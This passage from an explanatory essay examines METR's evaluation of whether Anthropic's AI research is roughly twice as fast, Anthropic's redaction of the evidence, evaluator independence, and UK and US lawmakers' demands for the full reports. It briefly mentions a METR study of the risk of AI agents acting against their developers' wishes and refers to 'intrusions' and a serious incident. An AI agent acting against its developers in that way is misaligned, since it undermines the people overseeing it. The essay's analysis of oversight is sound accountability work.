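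Even this access had limits. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews, did not ask to try the unreleased models, and could be refused individual requests.

The private material did add to what the public had been told. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models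 was low, and also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers of the November assessment cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, the missing material included indicators of algorithmic progress, analyses of what limits development and projections of future results.

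People made these cuts, so the assessment is not an example of machine processing, but it still leaves readers without some of the evidence. Unlike most of the other omissions, this one was marked. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, which a caseworker reading an AI summary does not get.

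According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that METR would receive "employee-like access", adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. It presents evaluators as a way to make the company accountable without publishing such material.

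The reason is plausible. A detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same, so the reason has some force even for people with no interest in Anthropic's profits. But it also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot check whether it applies to any particular cut. METR reported the reason without endorsing it, and Brinsa quotes METR as writing that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

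Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that, apart from what the report noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report examined the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, and a study of that risk may reveal less to competitors than a study of research speed.

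Trust in METR's judgment depends partly on its independence. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access and free use of their models. The lack of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still needs the company's permission to conduct another review. This could make it reluctant to publish a harsh verdict, although nothing in these reviews shows that this happened.

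Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, requested the full report on 27 November. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the report or the omitted information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

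Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. American lawmakers have made similar demands about the intrusions. In August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs. Anthropic later published the transcript of the most serious incident.

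Byrne's argument answers the objection to publication, though each additional copy increases the risk of a leak. The committee would also need technical help, because METR found several plausible interpretations for much of the redacted evidence, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it. The evidence is so ambiguous that a second team of evaluators with the same access would be a better check than more readers of the public version. If that team worked separately from METR and reached a different estimate, outsiders would learn how much the "twice as fast" finding depended on who interpreted the records.
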